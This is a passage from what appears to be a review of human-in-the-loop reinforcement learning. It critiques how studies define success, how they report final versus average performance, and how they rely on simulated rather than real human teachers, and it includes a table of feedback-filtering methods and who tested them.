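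Generous definitions of success have a similar effect. Rosenfeld and colleagues counted a student's agent as successful if it beat the standard agent in either average or final performance. A suggestion that changes nothing would pass one such test half the time by chance, and would pass at least one of two independent tests 75% of the time. The two measures are related, so the true figure is between 50% and 75%. The failures in Mario are more striking because they happened under this lenient rule.

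Reporting only final performance can hide a gain as well as a loss. In Pursuit, shaping cut the average number of turns by 69% over all of training but by only 29% at the end, because the agents without it had largely caught up. With a policy-invariant method, all agents should eventually perform equally well if they train for long enough, so the final score can't show whether the suggestions helped.

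A "final" result may also just be the result when the experimenter stopped. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared methods on simulated robots after 8,000 or 12,000 steps under human supervision. HIL-SERL, which learns from corrections without checking them, had learned almost nothing by then, but it eventually reached 100% success in Wang and Wang's experiment.

### Who made the suggestions

Many filters for non-expert suggestions have been tested little with actual non-experts. The table lists the main filters from earlier sections, along with the method from *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which the agent learns how best to use a person's feedback.

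| Method | What it does with suggestions | Who made them |
|---|---|---|
| Rosalia and colleagues | Lets the agent break a harmful rule | Strong and weak Pac-Man players |
| Mandel and colleagues | Asks for actions where they could help most | Programs, and later two educators |
| HAI-GO and HUBS-GO | Drop subgoals that don't help | The authors |
| PIES and its bandit versions | Fade out or drop advice | Programs |
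| HuGE | Uses comparisons only to guide exploration | Programs, and 109 volunteers in the largest human test |
| Advise | Weighs verdicts by a fixed trust | A program, and later 26 volunteers |
| REPaIR | Keeps, inverts or discards each verdict | A program and a camera system |
| CANDERE-COACH | Drops or flips verdicts that look wrong | A program |
| Yamagata and colleagues | Estimate each teacher's reliability | A program that had learned the game |
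| MTIRL, Crowd-PrefRL and TriTrust-PBRL | Weigh teachers by agreement or by a learned reward | Programs |
| Dagenais and David | Weigh advice by its uncertainty | The authors |
| Q-OIL | Lets the task reward override corrections | People used to remote control, and programs |
| *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* | Adapts how it uses feedback | People and programs |

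The quadrant rule in Pac-Man is a rare case of a filter dealing with a harmful rule that people had actually proposed. Most of the other filters were tested on errors that an experimenter had designed.

Research on learning from preferences has the same gap. In the review mentioned earlier, Muslimani and Taylor found that fewer than half of 45 studies had tested their algorithm with people other than the authors. Only 41% of the studies with human participants included non-experts, which is at most about nine of the 45. None gave enough information about who the participants were.

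Muslimani and Taylor later ran an experiment with 16 participants, of whom 12 worked or studied in AI or machine learning and three came from outside computer science. They found that participants' background had no significant effect on the results, but with only three outsiders they were unlikely to detect one.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, which shares both authors with the review, had eight participants, six of whom had expertise in AI, machine learning or reinforcement learning. In about an hour, participants rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They could choose their own scale and used between 4 and 12 grades. Agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

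That is encouraging, but the instructions helped participants by telling them that slow, controlled movements were better than fast ones, and that several hops in a row were better than one. The study therefore shows that people can apply a standard that someone has explained to them. Using non-experts with a wrong idea of good hopping would have been a harder test.

*CueLearner* used simulated teachers before a final test with human feedback, because having people label so many runs would have been impractical. Simulated teachers are more misleading in some cases than in others. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained agents to play Atari games from comparisons of short clips. In most games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 5,500 simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. At that ratio, a designer who needs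 3,000 answers in simulation would need about 5,000 from people. In Pac-Man, however, human answers were more useful than simulated ones.

Adding errors to a simulated teacher makes it a harder test for an algorithm, but doesn't necessarily make it more like a person. The algorithms in *B-Pref* often did poorly once the teacher could give wrong answers. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) tried simulated people who made random mistakes or paid too little or too much attention to the end of a clip, and each version lowered performance. Such tests show which errors an algorithm can tolerate, but which errors people make is still an open question.

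A poor simulated supervisor can change which method performs best. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise robots that learned by six methods, and ranked the methods by final success. They then repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors. The first took over at random, as often as people did, the second when the robot's action was poor, and the third when the robot had recently made little progress. Only the third produced the same ranking as the people. Random takeovers made HIL-SERL look better than it should have, and takeovers triggered by poor actions did the same for a method that imitates corrections.

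The progress-based supervisor still imitated people only crudely. On held-out data, people were in control at only 17.5% of the moments when it predicted they would be. The ranking was also based on only four people and two tasks, so it might change with other people. But anyone who had used random takeovers to choose a method would have relied on the wrong ranking.

Few studies have directly tested a filter on real people's answers. One that did, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), collected comparisons from a crowd for three tasks in which a simulated robot had to stand, walk or run. It concluded that simulated answers are a good substitute for human ones in some circumstances. It also found that agents did not get meaningfully better when trained only on comparisons about which the annotators largely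 agreed. Filtering by agreement may select easy comparisons, such as one between a robot that walks and one that has fallen over, which teach little to an agent that can already walk.
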